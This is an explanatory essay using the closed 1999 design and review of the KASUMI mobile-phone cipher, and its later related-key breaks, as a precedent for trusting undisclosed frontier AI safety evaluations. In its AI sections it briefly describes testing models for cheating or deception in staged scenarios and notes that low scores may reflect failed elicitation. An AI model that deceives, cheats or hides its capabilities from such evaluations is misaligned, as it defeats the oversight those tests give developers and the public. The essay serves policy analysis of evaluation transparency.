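# The KASUMI cipher as a precedent for trusting undisclosed AI safety evaluations

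## What is being compared: a cipher review and an AI safety evaluation

Encryption in third-generation (3G) mobile phones is built on a cipher called KASUMI. A closed group of experts designed it against a deadline in the second half of 1999 by modifying MISTY1, which Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric had published in 1997. A few outside academics then had a month to look for weaknesses. Everyone else had to trust their conclusions until 2000, when the specification and summaries of the reviews came out.

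Developers of the most capable AI models now ask for similar trust. Before releasing a model, a developer tests whether it could help someone do things like build a weapon or break into a computer network, and announces that the risk is acceptable. Outsiders usually cannot repeat the tests and often see only part of what the testers found. *Closed assurance* is a claim of safety that rests on tests or reasons outsiders cannot inspect. We can study it through KASUMI because cryptanalysts (researchers who look for ways to break ciphers) have had access to the design for more than two decades, so we can compare their findings with what the original experts said.

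### The organisations behind KASUMI

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, writes technical standards for telephone and radio systems, including GSM, the dominant mobile system of the 1990s. GSM's successor was meant to work worldwide. *Cryptographic Algorithms for UMTS* (Nyberg, 2004) recounts that in 1998 ETSI and four other standards bodies, from Japan, North America and South Korea, formed the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) to write one set of specifications. A Chinese body joined soon after.

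SAGE, the Security Algorithms Group of Experts, is the ETSI committee that designs ciphers. Another committee states its requirements (speed, size, exportability, whether the cipher will be public), and SAGE designs a cipher to meet them. Unlike ETSI's other technical committees, SAGE is "a closed group with an appointed membership", according to 3GPP's *Criteria for cryptographic algorithm design process* (2001). 3GPP first approved that paper in June 1999, while it was deciding how to obtain its own ciphers. SAGE has specified all the standardised security algorithms particular to 3GPP's 3G, 4G and 5G systems, according to ETSI's *Security Algorithms Group of Experts (SAGE) Activity Report 2022*.

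### How a block cipher works

A block cipher uses a secret key to scramble data in fixed-size blocks. KASUMI turns each 64-bit block into another 64-bit block using a 128-bit key. Anyone with the key can undo the scrambling, and the output should look random to everyone else.

The scrambling happens in rounds, which are repetitions of one fairly simple step. In KASUMI's official specification, 3GPP (2001) sets out eight of them. Each round splits the block into two 32-bit halves and computes:

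new right half = old left half

new left half = old right half ⊕ f(old left half, round key)

Here ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ, and f is a mixing function built from lookup tables and simple logical operations. A single round hides very little because half of the data comes through unchanged, so the cipher relies on repeated rounds for its security.

KASUMI's key schedule supplies the key material for each round. It splits the 128-bit key into eight 16-bit words, then makes a second set of eight by combining each word with a fixed constant. Each round uses all eight positions once, taking some words from the first set and some from the second, and rotates some of them by a fixed number of places. Flipping a single bit of the key therefore flips exactly one bit of the key material in every round, at a predictable position. This regularity makes the cipher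 cheap to build in hardware, and it also matters for one class of attack.

### What counts as a break

The simplest attack is exhaustive key search, which means trying every key until one works. KASUMI has 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tested a trillion keys a second would take about 10^19 years to try them all.

Exhaustive search is impractical at that key length, but cryptographers still measure other attacks against it. They count a cipher as broken once somebody finds a substantially faster method, even one that no existing computer could carry out. 3GPP included this standard in its requirements. According to its *General Report on the Design, Specification and Evaluation* (2001), attacks that needed significantly less work than exhaustive search "should be impossible", and designers were to plan for at least 20 years of use.

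No one knows how to prove this for a practical cipher. SAGE's task force acknowledged in the same report that it had tested KASUMI against well-known attacks but could not rule out new ones. Analysts therefore practise on weakened versions. A reduced-round attack works when some of the rounds are missing, and the security margin is the gap between the largest number of rounds anyone can break and the full number. *A Practical-Time Attack on the A5/3 Cryptosystem* (Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir, 2010) quotes KASUMI's designers and evaluators, who reported attacks on five rounds and thought these might extend to six with more work, "but not to the full 8 round KASUMI". That left a margin of three rounds, or perhaps two.

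Margins of this sort depend on who has looked for attacks and for how long, so a wide margin after a month of work by a few people is weaker evidence than the same margin after ten years of work by many. *A related-key rectangle attack on the full KASUMI* (Biham, Dunkelman and Keller, 2005) notes that published attacks had reached six rounds, then presents an attack on all eight.

### Single-key and related-key attacks

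A single-key attack needs only data encrypted under one unknown key. The attacker may have a great deal of that data and may even choose which messages the key's owner encrypts. 3GPP informally defined an attack as predicting one more input-output pair noticeably better than chance, given almost 2^64 chosen blocks "under an unknown key".

In a related-key attack, the attacker also sees data encrypted under other keys. He knows none of the keys, but he knows how they are related, for instance that one key equals another with certain bits flipped. Bellare and Kohno's *A Theoretical Treatment of Related-Key Attacks* defines security against these attacks precisely, using a game. A secret key K is chosen at random, and the attacker submits a block x and a rule φ for changing the key. In one version of the game, he receives x encrypted under the changed key φ(K). In the other, he receives the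 output of a random scrambling unrelated to the cipher. The cipher is secure if no attacker with realistic resources can do much better than guessing at which version he is playing.

Whether a cipher resists related-key attacks depends on which rules φ the attacker may use to change the key. If the only rule leaves the key unchanged, the game is the ordinary single-key one. Bellare and Kohno proved that no cipher is secure if the attacker may use any rule. A claim that a cipher resists related-key attacks is therefore incomplete unless it names the permitted rules. Bellare and Kohno's example of a failure is DES, the American encryption standard of 1977. Flipping every bit of a DES key and every bit of the message also flips every bit of the output, which an attacker can detect with two queries.

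An attacker would have little chance of getting such data from a 3G telephone. Nyberg describes how the login procedure computes the encryption key from the subscriber's permanent secret and a fresh random number. An eavesdropper cannot make the phone flip some bits of its key and start again. Waiting for a suitable pair of keys would not help either, because the chance that two random 128-bit keys differ in one particular pattern is 1 in 2^128. For these reasons 3GPP judged related-key attacks to be "of very little practical significance", but added that it would prefer to avoid even academic ones for a published algorithm.

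The judgement is reasonable, but it is about the telephone system, not the cipher. The same cipher would not be protected in a product that handles keys carelessly. WEP, the first encryption scheme for Wi-Fi, failed because its keys were related in a known way. Even the telephone system's encryption method, which 3GPP calls f8, runs KASUMI under two keys that differ by a fixed constant. Nyberg reports that a corrected proof of f8's security assumes a block cipher that withstands related-key attacks. If KASUMI does not withstand them, the proof no longer applies to it, although that alone would not let anyone listen to a call.

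### What a frontier AI safety evaluation is

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier" to mean general-purpose AI whose performance is at most a year behind the best. A safety evaluation of such a model tests whether it has a dangerous ability or tendency, or whether the safeguards around it work.

One ability testers measure is whether the model could break into a defended company network without human help. They cannot let it attack a real company, so they build practice networks with known flaws and count how many it breaks into. For biological weapons, the tests are further from the real danger, and testers make do with written questions or with trials of whether novices do better at harmless laboratory work when the model helps them. To look for a bad tendency, testers stage a situation in which cheating or deception would benefit the model and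 record how often it cheats or deceives. To test safeguards, they try to talk the model into doing things its developer trained it to refuse.

A low score is hard to interpret because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to bring it out. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and it includes better prompts, software tools, extra training and the use of a version that does not refuse. The number of tries also matters. If a model solves a task one time in ten, and the tries are independent, ten tries give it a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10). Two testers can therefore accurately report very different figures for the same model if one allows a single attempt and the other allows ten.

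The developer then compares the result with a threshold, a level of ability at which it has said in advance it will require stronger protections. It may release a model that falls below the threshold with ordinary safeguards, but otherwise it has to add protections, restrict access or hold the model back. It usually reports the tests and the decision in a document called a system card.

An AI safety evaluation that finds no danger has much in common with a cipher review that finds no attack. In both cases, skilled people searched and found nothing, and the value of that result depends on how hard they searched. But unlike a cipher, which is fixed once the standard is final, AI systems change constantly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

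### Five things that can be open or closed

An assessment can be open in some respects and secret in others, though people often call it simply "open" or "secret". In 1999, 3GPP treated publishing the algorithm and publishing the evaluators' methods and results as separate decisions. It observed that if only the conclusions were published, trust would depend largely on trust in the experts. Counting the reasons for decisions and the position of the assessors, there are five things to distinguish.

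| What can be open or closed | In a cipher review | In an AI safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The object assessed | The full specification, from which anyone can build the cipher | The model itself, or enough access to test the released version |
| The method | The attacks that reviewers tried and the time they spent | The tasks, prompts, tools, number of attempts and scoring rules |
| The results | How far each attack got, including partial successes | Scores and observed behaviour, including unwelcome findings |
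| The reasons | The design rationale: why the designers made each choice | Why the threshold sits where it does, and why the results justify release |
| The identity and terms of the assessors | Who they were, who chose and paid them, and what they could publish | The same, plus how much access and time they had |

A bare verdict such as "no practical attacks" or "below the threshold" does not count as open results, because it gives a reader nothing to check. A specification, in turn, does not give the reasons for a design. Anyone can read in 3GPP's specification that KASUMI shifts one of its key words by 13 places, but the reason for choosing 13 rather than 11 belongs in the design rationale.

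Of the five, the object under review is the only one whose disclosure makes up for much of the secrecy about the others. Anyone who has the cipher can choose a method and produce results without asking permission. If a developer publishes every score but gives no access to the model, outsiders have more to read but can still test very little.

There are decent reasons to keep some evaluation material secret. Test questions lose their value if they leak into a model's training data, and a good test of bioweapons knowledge may be dangerous to publish. It also matters who gets access and when. 3GPP considered keeping an algorithm secret during design and review and publishing it afterwards. Brundage and colleagues propose that company boards and some regulators receive full audit reports while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. The value of a published result also depends on the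 terms under which outside assessors work, and Brundage and colleagues point out that these contracts are now rarely public and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

### What would make KASUMI a precedent

The comparison between KASUMI and AI models depends on the people giving the assurance having similar incentives in both cases, and to a fair degree they do. 3GPP wanted its algorithms by December 1999, and the task force that designed and checked them included manufacturers with equipment to sell. AI developers also work to launch dates and often test their own products. The parallel is weaker when it comes to who a mistake would harm. Phone companies would have had to run their own networks on a bad cipher, while much of the harm from a misjudged AI model could fall on people who never dealt with its developer.

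The limits on outside checking should also be similar, so the closer match is the months before KASUMI was opened to outsiders in 2000. Until then an outsider could do nothing with the cipher, which is roughly the position of someone today who wants to verify an evaluation of a model they cannot freely examine. After 2000, anyone with a computer and the training could attack KASUMI. Checking an AI evaluation may still require expensive computing, access that only the developer can grant, and in some fields knowledge that is unsafe to spread.

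Lastly, we can learn from a precedent only if its outcome is known. KASUMI meets this condition well because its designers' claims and the later attacks are both documented. We cannot tell from one cipher how often closed groups of experts get things wrong. But frontier models have no public record of comparable length, and their developers are asking for trust before one exists.

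## How KASUMI was designed, reviewed and published

When engineers designed GSM's encryption, publishing the design criteria "was just not an option", according to *On the Security of 3GPP Networks* (2000), a talk at the EUROCRYPT cryptography conference. In its June 1999 paper on how to obtain ciphers, 3GPP observed that GSM's history showed how hard it is to keep a widely used algorithm secret. It assumed that people would trust an open algorithm more, and that it would seriously damage trust if someone published a flaw in a secret one. Yet 3GPP chose a process that outsiders could not examine until the design was final, mainly because it was short of time.

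### Why 3GPP chose a closed process

3GPP needed one algorithm, f8, to encrypt calls and data, and another, f9, to detect tampering with control messages between phone and network. It considered adopting a public algorithm unchanged, modifying a public one confidentially, inviting anyone to submit designs, and commissioning a group of experts.

3GPP graded each option with pluses, zeros and minuses. Inviting submissions received a plus for both public trust and the strength of the result, but a minus for time. Commissioning a group received a plus for time, a zero for strength, and a grade between minus and zero for public trust. 3GPP added that the grades for strength and trust would depend on the evaluation.

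3GPP decided against an open call for designs because it would take too long. Designs would take at least six months to come in, and choosing one with public review would take another year or longer. A commissioned group would need three to four months to design the algorithms and two to three months to evaluate them. Both algorithms were due by December, so 3GPP called a commissioned design and review "the only viable solution". It recommended publishing the algorithms once the experts had finished.

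The two to three months seem somewhat inconsistent with another estimate in the same paper, where 3GPP expected evaluation to take six months or more for a new design and two months for an existing algorithm that had already received serious public analysis. KASUMI falls between these cases because it is a modified version of MISTY1, a well-studied cipher. Earlier analysis of MISTY1 is evidence for KASUMI's security only to the extent that it still holds after the modifications, so a lot depends on what SAGE changed and why.

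3GPP had already planned for public scrutiny to come late. Its *Proposed method for acquiring cryptographic algorithms for 3G systems* (1999), which its security working group drafted in April, scheduled a closed evaluation followed by a public one, part of which would run while manufacturers built the algorithms into their equipment. The working group accepted that criticism might arrive when the system was already in commercial use, and wrote that somebody would need to handle the replies carefully. Outsiders could still find a flaw, but fixing it by then would be expensive. The June paper also left open who would take responsibility for the algorithms if someone broke them and money was lost.

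### How the task force worked

SAGE's task force formally began work in mid-August 1999. According to the general report by 3GPP (2001), it consisted of SAGE's regular members, the designer of MISTY and three manufacturers: Ericsson, Motorola and Nokia. 3GPP's budget covered 550 working days, including about 220 for designing and specifying the algorithms and 230 for evaluating them. The manufacturers spent roughly another 83 days on evaluation at their own expense, so by these figures more work went into evaluation than design.

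It started from an existing cipher to save time, and it preferred MISTY to the alternatives mainly because MISTY suited hardware and came with mathematical proofs of limits on how well two standard attacks can work. In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference spreads. In linear cryptanalysis, the attacker looks for simple equations between bits of the message, the output and the key that hold more or less often than they would by chance. Matsui's proofs assume that the pieces of key material are independent of one another, and they do not cover attacks that use related keys.

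A design team proposed a first version of KASUMI, and a separate evaluation team attacked it. The teams met to discuss the results, the designers revised the cipher, and the evaluators attacked it again. At a second meeting, the teams settled everything except small details, and they worked together more closely from then on. Two parties outside both teams then programmed the algorithms from the written specification to check that it was complete and correct.

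Having a separate team evaluate a cipher is better than having the designers check their own work. The task force later said that it had strengthened one of KASUMI's inner functions because its own evaluators had found minor weaknesses. But the designers and evaluators answered to the same task force and worked to the same deadline.

KASUMI's designers wrote that they had "deliberately avoided over-designing the algorithm". They wanted protection against practical attacks without the overhead of a very wide margin against theoretical ones, which included related-key attacks.

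By mid-November the design was ready for outside review. 3GPP's security working group selected three groups of well-known cryptologists: a consortium led by Leuven University in Belgium, Cryptolog in Paris, and Royal Holloway College in London. They received the specification, statistical test data and a summary of the task force's own evaluation, and had four weeks to review the design.

### What SAGE changed in MISTY1, and why

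The evaluation report TR 33.909 (3GPP, 2000) gives reasons for the changes. These reasons refer to the parts of the mixing function that KASUMI repeats in each round. Most of the mixing happens in a function, FO, which applies a smaller function, FI, three times. FI scrambles 16 bits using two lookup tables, S7 and S9, which replace 7-bit and 9-bit values respectively with others of the same length. Another function, FL, takes little computation, mixes in more of the key and makes individual bits harder to follow through the rounds.

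| Change from MISTY1 | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Move the FL functions | Simpler hardware; slightly slower, but other changes make up for it |
| Remove one piece of key material from FO | Simpler and faster hardware |
| Add rotations to FL | Assumed to make cryptanalysis harder, at no cost in size or speed |
| Rearrange the bits of S7 | Not a significant change; the designers found no better table for hardware |
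| Replace S9 | Smaller and possibly faster hardware |
| Use S7 a second time in FI | Significantly higher security, but bigger hardware |
| Remove the FI functions from the key schedule | Smaller hardware, quicker key set-up, or both |
| Add constants and rotations to the key schedule | Avoids repeating the same key material in different rounds |

SAGE made four of these eight changes for hardware reasons and three for security, and it regarded the change to S7 as insignificant. The reasons it gave are brief, and some are only expectations. It reported that the formulas for the new S9's output bits have 11.2 terms on average, compared with 11.7 in MISTY1, but it only assumed that the rotations in FL help.

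Using S7 a second time made FI stronger but took up more space on the chip. The designers expected to recover that space by simplifying the key schedule.

MISTY1 runs the key through FI to produce part of its key material, so the effects of a small change in the key are hard to predict. KASUMI's designers removed this step, which left the regular, predictable key schedule described earlier. They wrote of the change, "We expect that related key attacks do not work for this structure."

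They gave no argument for that expectation. Five pages later, the report describes related-key attacks on four- and five-round versions of KASUMI. The four-round attack uses about 512 pairs of messages encrypted under two keys that differ in a single bit. The five-round attack needs about 390,000 pairs on average and roughly 70 billion (2^36) steps, which an ordinary computer can manage.

Both attacks exploit the same pattern. With the right choice of messages and keys, the attacker can correctly predict a difference at the end of the third round half the time. The pattern exists because one word of the key enters early in each of the first three rounds. The task force noted that feeding in the key's words in another order could destroy the pattern but might create similar ones elsewhere.

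The designers' sentence is compatible with these attacks only if "do not work" means "do not work against all eight rounds". Even then, the attacks gave reason for concern, because related keys greatly reduced the work of breaking five rounds. A single-key attack that the task force found on five rounds needed 2^38 chosen messages and about 2^80 small operations, and using related keys reduced the work by a factor of roughly 2^44. The task force wrote that it had found no related-key attack beyond five rounds, but cryptanalysts showed in 2005 that its expectation about such attacks was wrong.

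SAGE had considered a more complicated key schedule, along with extra rounds and a stronger FO, and rejected them all "as adding complexity for no practical gain". The hardware limits seem to have left room for a stronger key schedule, even though the encryption algorithm needs some circuitry besides KASUMI and the designers also wanted low power consumption. 3GPP's working limit for the encryption algorithm was 10,000 logic gates, the basic units of a circuit, and a trial realisation of KASUMI used fewer than 3,000.

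The simpler key schedule also cast some doubt on whether the proofs that had made MISTY attractive applied to KASUMI. Someone raised the concern that KASUMI's key material might not be independent enough, and the task force replied that it had "no indications in this direction".

### What the outside reviewers found

None of the three groups found an attack on the full cipher. 3GPP named the groups in its general report but called them Evaluators 1, 2 and 3 in the evaluation report, so readers cannot tell which findings came from the Leuven, Paris or London group.

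Evaluator 1 combined several structural properties of the cipher into what it called an "academic" attack on six rounds, and found a related-key attack on five. It warned that other tricks might let an attacker "pile up" the cipher's imperfections, and suggested minor modifications to remove the ones it had seen. It approved f8 only for 3GPP's system and advised against using it anywhere else.

Its main recommendation was to reconsider adding a fourth round to FO. With three rounds, an attacker needs only four chosen inputs to distinguish FO from a random permutation. The task force accepted that a fourth round would improve the security margin and help against some attacks, but objected that it would require reworking the key schedule and probably more gates. It judged the existing margins adequate for 3GPP and saw "no real justification for delaying the delivery of the algorithms".

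The task force wrote that it had revisited this question "at length", but it cannot have had much time to do so. The design was completed in mid-November, and the refusal already appears in a draft of ETSI SAGE's *Report on the Evaluation of 3GPP Standard Confidentiality and Integrity Algorithms* (1999) dated 22 December, about five weeks later. The outside review took four of those weeks.

Evaluator 2 was the least comfortable. It found no weaknesses and trusted MISTY as a foundation, but it was not always sure why SAGE had made its changes. It lacked evidence that some of them were safe, and singled out the key schedule. It also felt it had too little time for a serious assessment.

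The task force answered that many of the reasons were in the evaluation report, and that it had simplified the key schedule to save gates and power. This suggests that a paid reviewer had the full specification but worked without a full explanation of the design choices. Evaluator 2 had also asked for evidence that the changes did not introduce weaknesses, which the task force's explanation of their purpose did not provide.

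Evaluator 2 also worried that f8 runs KASUMI twice under two closely related keys when it starts up. The designers thought any weakness there would have emerged during the work on related-key attacks. They also ran further statistical tests and called the results satisfactory.

Statistical tests are weak evidence on this point because a cipher can pass them and still be broken by someone who knows how it works. A typical test checks that flipping a single bit of the message or key changes about half of the output bits. KASUMI passed that test with only four rounds, but the task force could break versions with four and even five rounds.

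Evaluator 2 tried related-key attacks and reported finding nothing exploitable. Evaluator 1 examined the same cipher in the same four weeks and found an attack on five rounds. If 3GPP had hired only Evaluator 2, its outside review would have shown no sign of weakness to related-key attacks.

Evaluator 3 spent about 20 person-days on the work. It found only theoretical shortcuts against six rounds and concluded that eight offered a sufficient margin against the techniques of the day. It made three smaller criticisms:

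- The constants in the key schedule follow a regular pattern. The task force took the point, but would deal with it only if something else forced a change to the algorithm.
- f9 should process the length of a message before the message itself. The task force had already rejected this for operational reasons and stood by its decision.
- Filling up keys shorter than 128 bits with zeros might help an attacker. The task force agreed and recommended repeating the short key instead.

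The agreement on short keys is unsurprising, because the task force had its own results on them. When a 64-bit key was padded with zeros, a related-key attack on five rounds needed only about ten messages encrypted under two keys.

Evaluator 3 also advised 3GPP to update the evaluation at least every five years and warned that people with more time and resources "may well find attacks" that it had missed. The task force adopted the five-year recommendation in its own conclusions.

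An attack on f9 soon showed the value of more time. Evaluator 1 had considered a way to forge f9's tamper check that needed 2^64 chosen messages. In May 2000, the cryptographers Knudsen and Mitchell privately described an attack that needed about 2^48, some 65,000 times fewer. The new attack was still far from practical, but SAGE added it to the final evaluation report.

### What the summaries left out

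3GPP's decision-makers also received a one-page letter, ETSI SAGE's *Results of independent evaluation of 3GPP f8 and f9 algorithms* (28 December 1999). The task force wrote that the reviewers had found no practical attacks, that the algorithms had "a reasonable amount of leeway", and that the reviewers' attacks did not differ substantially from those the designers had anticipated. It had considered each suggested change but was submitting the algorithms unchanged, because some of the changes would have slowed them down or used more power.

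All of this agrees with the longer report, but the letter does not mention that one group had felt short of time and unsure about the reasons for the changes, or that the wish to deliver on time had been a reason against the fourth round. A sceptical reader would most want to know these facts, and anyone who read only the letter would have come away more confident than the reviews justified.

The longer report has a similar problem with the security margin. The task force's comment that attacks on five rounds might extend to six was already out of date in the December draft, because Evaluators 1 and 3 had both reported attacks or theoretical weaknesses at six. The final version keeps the comment, even though a few pages later it describes two attacks on six rounds, the less demanding of which needs about 2^53 chosen messages and 2^100 encryptions. Both attacks were far from practical, but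 cryptographers still count such attacks, and these reduced the known margin from three rounds to two.

### From confidential draft to public report

The December draft has "Public Report" on its cover and "3GPP Task Force CONFIDENTIAL" at the top of its pages. It already contains the table of changes in prose form, the three reviews and nearly all of the replies, in almost the same words as the final version. SAGE therefore wrote down its reasons at the time and intended to publish them, rather than putting them together afterwards in response to critics.

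On 28 December the task force told 3GPP that the specification, the report on its work and the evaluation report could be made public. ETSI SAGE's *Finalisation of the f8 and f9 algorithm design work* (1999) recommended publishing all three to increase confidence in the algorithms, but left the decision to 3GPP. It also suggested that if 3GPP kept the specification secret, it should consider withholding the evaluation report too, because of the technical detail in it. The task force warned in the general report that publication might prompt attempts to discredit the algorithms "even if there is not much reality behind it".

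Lawyers and governments caused the delay that followed, while the cryptographers pressed for publication. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 33 industrial countries, controlled encryption with keys longer than 56 bits, and KASUMI uses 128-bit keys. The standards bodies behind 3GPP had asked for an assessment of possible export difficulties at their first meeting in 1999 (3GPP, 1999). When they met again on 18 January 2000, the algorithms were finished, but the bodies still had no clear answer.

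According to minutes circulated by 3GPP (2000), the January meeting could not agree to open publication because nobody was sure that all the governments concerned would permit it. Each standards body was to ask the relevant governments and report back by 17 July. In the meantime, manufacturers of equipment, components and test systems could obtain the algorithms under a licence and a non-disclosure agreement, as could licensed network operators. Anyone else had to persuade the standards bodies that granting access was in the best interests of 3GPP's members, which would have been difficult for an independent researcher hoping to publish an attack.

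In February the security working group wrote to SAGE that it also wanted to publish. 3GPP's *Delivery of algorithm specifications* (2000) explains that the specification and the evaluation report had to wait for the standards bodies, and that only the report on the task force's work could be published immediately. 3GPP approved that report in March. It gives the budget, the names of the reviewers and the verdict that the algorithms were "well fitted for their intended use". Until September, the public had this favourable verdict but could not examine the cipher.

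When the standards bodies met in Beijing on 18 and 19 July, the European, Japanese and Korean members had permission to publish, but the American one was still waiting for it. The minutes (3GPP, 2000) show that the members with permission agreed to delay publication until 15 August to accommodate the American body. At the same meeting, a Mr Lilly reported that the GSM Association, which represents mobile operators, was considering building a new GSM cipher, A5/3, around KASUMI.

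So people were considering a second use for KASUMI before any outsider could analyse it freely. The task force had written that it did not intend to produce "general-purpose algorithms for multiple unknown applications", and Evaluator 1 had approved f8 only for 3GPP's system. These limits mattered especially for related-key attacks, which the task force had dismissed because of how 3GPP's system handles its keys.

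ETSI published the specification on its website on 4 September 2000. In its announcement, ETSI mentioned "three groups of independent experts" without naming them. Schlickmann (2000) passed on the announcement in an e-mail, *ETSI to distribute openly 3GPP algorithms*, and asked whether somebody from the three groups would like to comment.

The evaluation report took longer. 3GPP's *Status Report of SA_WG3 (Security)* (2000), prepared for a meeting in late September, said the evaluation report would now follow. SAGE finished editing it in October. In *Status Report to SA#10*, Walker (2000), who chaired 3GPP's security working group, submitted it for approval at a mid-December meeting. He attributed the late publication of the specification and the evaluation results to "procedural reasons".

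ETSI's download page for these documents, *3GPP Confidentiality and Integrity algorithms*, has the four parts of the specification and the evaluation report, but not the reviewers' own full reports. According to the page, companies that use the algorithms must sign an undertaking and obtain a patent licence from Mitsubishi. These conditions restrict who may build products with KASUMI, but anyone who downloaded the specification could study it and look for attacks.

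### What was closed, and for how long

| What was closed | When it became public | What the public received |
|---|---|---|
| The cipher | 4 September 2000 | The complete specification, with test data |
| The evaluators' methods | In outline in March 2000, in detail in late 2000 | The attacks and statistical tests tried; effort in days for the task force and for one outside group |
| The results | Late 2000 | The task force's findings in detail; the outside reviews in summary |
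| The design rationale | Late 2000 | A sentence or a short paragraph for each change |
| The reviewers' identity and terms | March 2000 | Names, selection and time allowed, but not who found what |

KASUMI's design rationale was therefore disclosed, but outsiders had to wait about a year after the design was complete to see it. They could see the cipher itself after a little over nine months. Manufacturers and operators could get the cipher earlier by signing a licence. Those without access in the meantime were mainly independent researchers, who had the most to gain from publishing an attack.

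By the time those researchers could read the specification, SAGE had submitted the final design and 3GPP had set up the licensing that let manufacturers build it. Disclosure came too late to influence the design, and the reasons it revealed for the key schedule were limited. Still, from late 2000 any cryptanalyst could test SAGE's judgement. They could read that SAGE expected related-key attacks to fail, see how far its own attacks had got, and try to extend them.

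## What outside cryptanalysts found after publication

After the specification came out, researchers took about five years to find an attack on all eight rounds of KASUMI, and another four to find one that runs on an ordinary PC. Both attacks use related keys and start from a pattern that SAGE's evaluators had described in 1999.

### Early attacks stopped at six rounds

In *Related Key Attacks on Reduced Round KASUMI*, which they presented at a conference in 2001, Blunden and Escott (2002) studied related keys because KASUMI's key schedule was much simpler than MISTY1's. Their attack on five rounds uses about 2^19 pairs of chosen messages, encrypted under keys that differ in one bit, and takes a little over 2^33 trials. They ran it in about five hours on a 400 MHz computer. Their six-round attack could take 2^112 trials, which is too many for any computer.

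Blunden and Escott's related-key attack reached six rounds, one more than SAGE's had. The two analyses are otherwise very similar. Both use the same pattern and trace it to the same cause. Blunden and Escott were not complete outsiders. Escott worked for the mobile operator Hutchison 3G, and the two had done part of the research at BTexaCT, a research arm of British Telecom.

Outside single-key attacks got no further than the six-round attacks already in SAGE's evaluation report. The best one that Biham and colleagues listed in 2005 was Ulrich Kühn's 2001 attack, which also covers six rounds and has roughly the same complexity, needing 2^55 chosen messages and 2^100 encryptions. In 2004, the published record therefore gave fair grounds for thinking that SAGE had judged the security margin correctly.

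### The first attack on all eight rounds

A differential is a prediction that a chosen difference between two inputs will lead to a particular difference some rounds later. Long differentials rarely succeed, because they must hold in every round and the probabilities multiply. The boomerang attack, which David Wagner published in 1999, avoids this by using two short differentials, one for each part of the cipher, and comparing four messages instead of two.

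SAGE knew about boomerang attacks. 3GPP's evaluation report lists them among the attacks the task force would investigate, but gives no result for them. Nobody had yet combined boomerang attacks with related keys. *Related-Key Boomerang and Rectangle Attacks* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2009) dates that step to 2004.

A year later, Biham and colleagues applied the combination to KASUMI. They extended Blunden and Escott's differential to cover the first four rounds, used a second differential for the next three, and recovered key material from the eighth. Their attack needs 2^54.6 chosen messages under four related keys and as much work as 2^76.1 encryptions. Exhaustive search takes 2^128 encryptions, so the attack counts as a break in the related-key setting.

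Nobody could have carried out the attack. The encrypted messages alone would fill more than 200 million gigabytes, and a machine that performed a trillion encryptions a second would need about 2,600 years. But the same paper also shows that an attacker can tell six-round KASUMI from a random scrambling with only 768 messages under four related keys.

The 2005 attack also invalidated the assumption behind the corrected security proof for 3GPP's encryption method. Biham and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently prove the whole system secure, but added that their results did not compromise the networks in practice.

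### Two hours on a PC

In January 2010, Dunkelman and colleagues reduced the work of a related-key attack on KASUMI to 2^32 encryptions, nearly 19 trillion times fewer than the 2005 attack needed. Their attack recovers the full 128-bit key using about 67 million (2^26) messages encrypted under four related keys and a gigabyte of memory. They ran it 100 times on one core of a PC and found the key 78 times. About half of the runs could finish in under 112 minutes, so the well-known figure of two hours is typical rather than guaranteed.

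They called it a sandwich attack because it divides seven of the rounds into three parts: three rounds at the top, one in the middle and three at the bottom. The top and bottom differentials each succeed a quarter of the time, and the attack needs each of them to hold twice:

(1/4)^2 × (1/4)^2 = 2^-8

Dunkelman and colleagues showed that the middle round of KASUMI reduces the chance of success by a factor of only 2^6, from 2^-8 to 2^-14. By the usual reasoning, the factor should be 2^32, for a total chance of 2^-40. An attacker with millions of messages can easily exploit a chance of 2^-14, or about one in 16,000.

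Calculations like this assume that the two differentials do not interfere with each other, but in some ciphers they do. Because KASUMI's official code was public, the three cryptographers could use it to check. They tested the prediction 100,000 times with randomly chosen keys, and the results matched closely.

### Why the simpler key schedule mattered

The differential exploits KASUMI's predictable key schedule over three rounds. In the second round, a chosen difference between the messages cancels the difference in the key. In the first and third rounds, the changed key bit enters the simple FL function, which combines it with a bit of the message. The message bit hides the change half the time in each of these two rounds, so the differential holds with a probability of one in four.

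The key schedule also moves each key word along by one place every round, so the same differential works again four rounds later if the attacker changes a different word of the key. The attack used this as the bottom half of the sandwich. Dunkelman and colleagues concluded that their attack cannot work on MISTY1, whose key schedule still has the FI step that SAGE removed.

The 2010 attack derives directly from SAGE's own analysis. Its differential is a slightly modified version of Blunden and Escott's, which is essentially the one in the designers' report. SAGE's evaluators asked how many rounds this differential would reach, and their answer of five was nearly right, but they missed that an attacker could use it twice.

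It would be harsh to blame KASUMI's designers for not inventing a technique that the rest of the field didn't find until 2004. Their decision to leave the key schedule unchanged is easier to criticise, because they already had a low-complexity attack on five rounds and knew what made it possible.

SAGE was also unlucky. Dunkelman and colleagues tried a variant of KASUMI in which two pieces of key material swap places in each round. The top and bottom differentials work as before, but the chance of joining them drops to zero. This swap adds no computation and would have stopped the attack, although others might have worked instead. SAGE could not have known which order was safer. Designers usually handle such uncertainty with a wide security margin, which SAGE had chosen not to provide.

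### What the 2010 attack does not show

When they first released the attack, Dunkelman and colleagues wrote that the changes to MISTY1 had "resulted in a much weaker cryptosystem". They later qualified this, writing that KASUMI is extremely weak if an attacker can use related keys, but that the attack implies nothing about its strength under a single key. They saw no sign of a practical vulnerability in the way GSM and 3G networks use KASUMI. They also called the process behind KASUMI "significantly more open" than the one behind GSM's earlier ciphers, A5/1 and A5/2, which stayed secret until researchers extracted them from handsets in 1999.

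Several obstacles prevent this attack from being used on a telephone call. The attacker needs four suitably related keys, which the login procedure prevents. The attacker must also choose the blocks that KASUMI encrypts and have other blocks decrypted, but 3GPP's f8 method allows neither. It uses KASUMI only to produce a stream of random-looking bits, which it combines with the call, and 3GPP notes that a secret starting value keeps the inputs to KASUMI hidden. A second version of the attack does not require decryption, but it needs 2^41 chosen messages and about 16 terabytes of storage, and its inventors did not run it.

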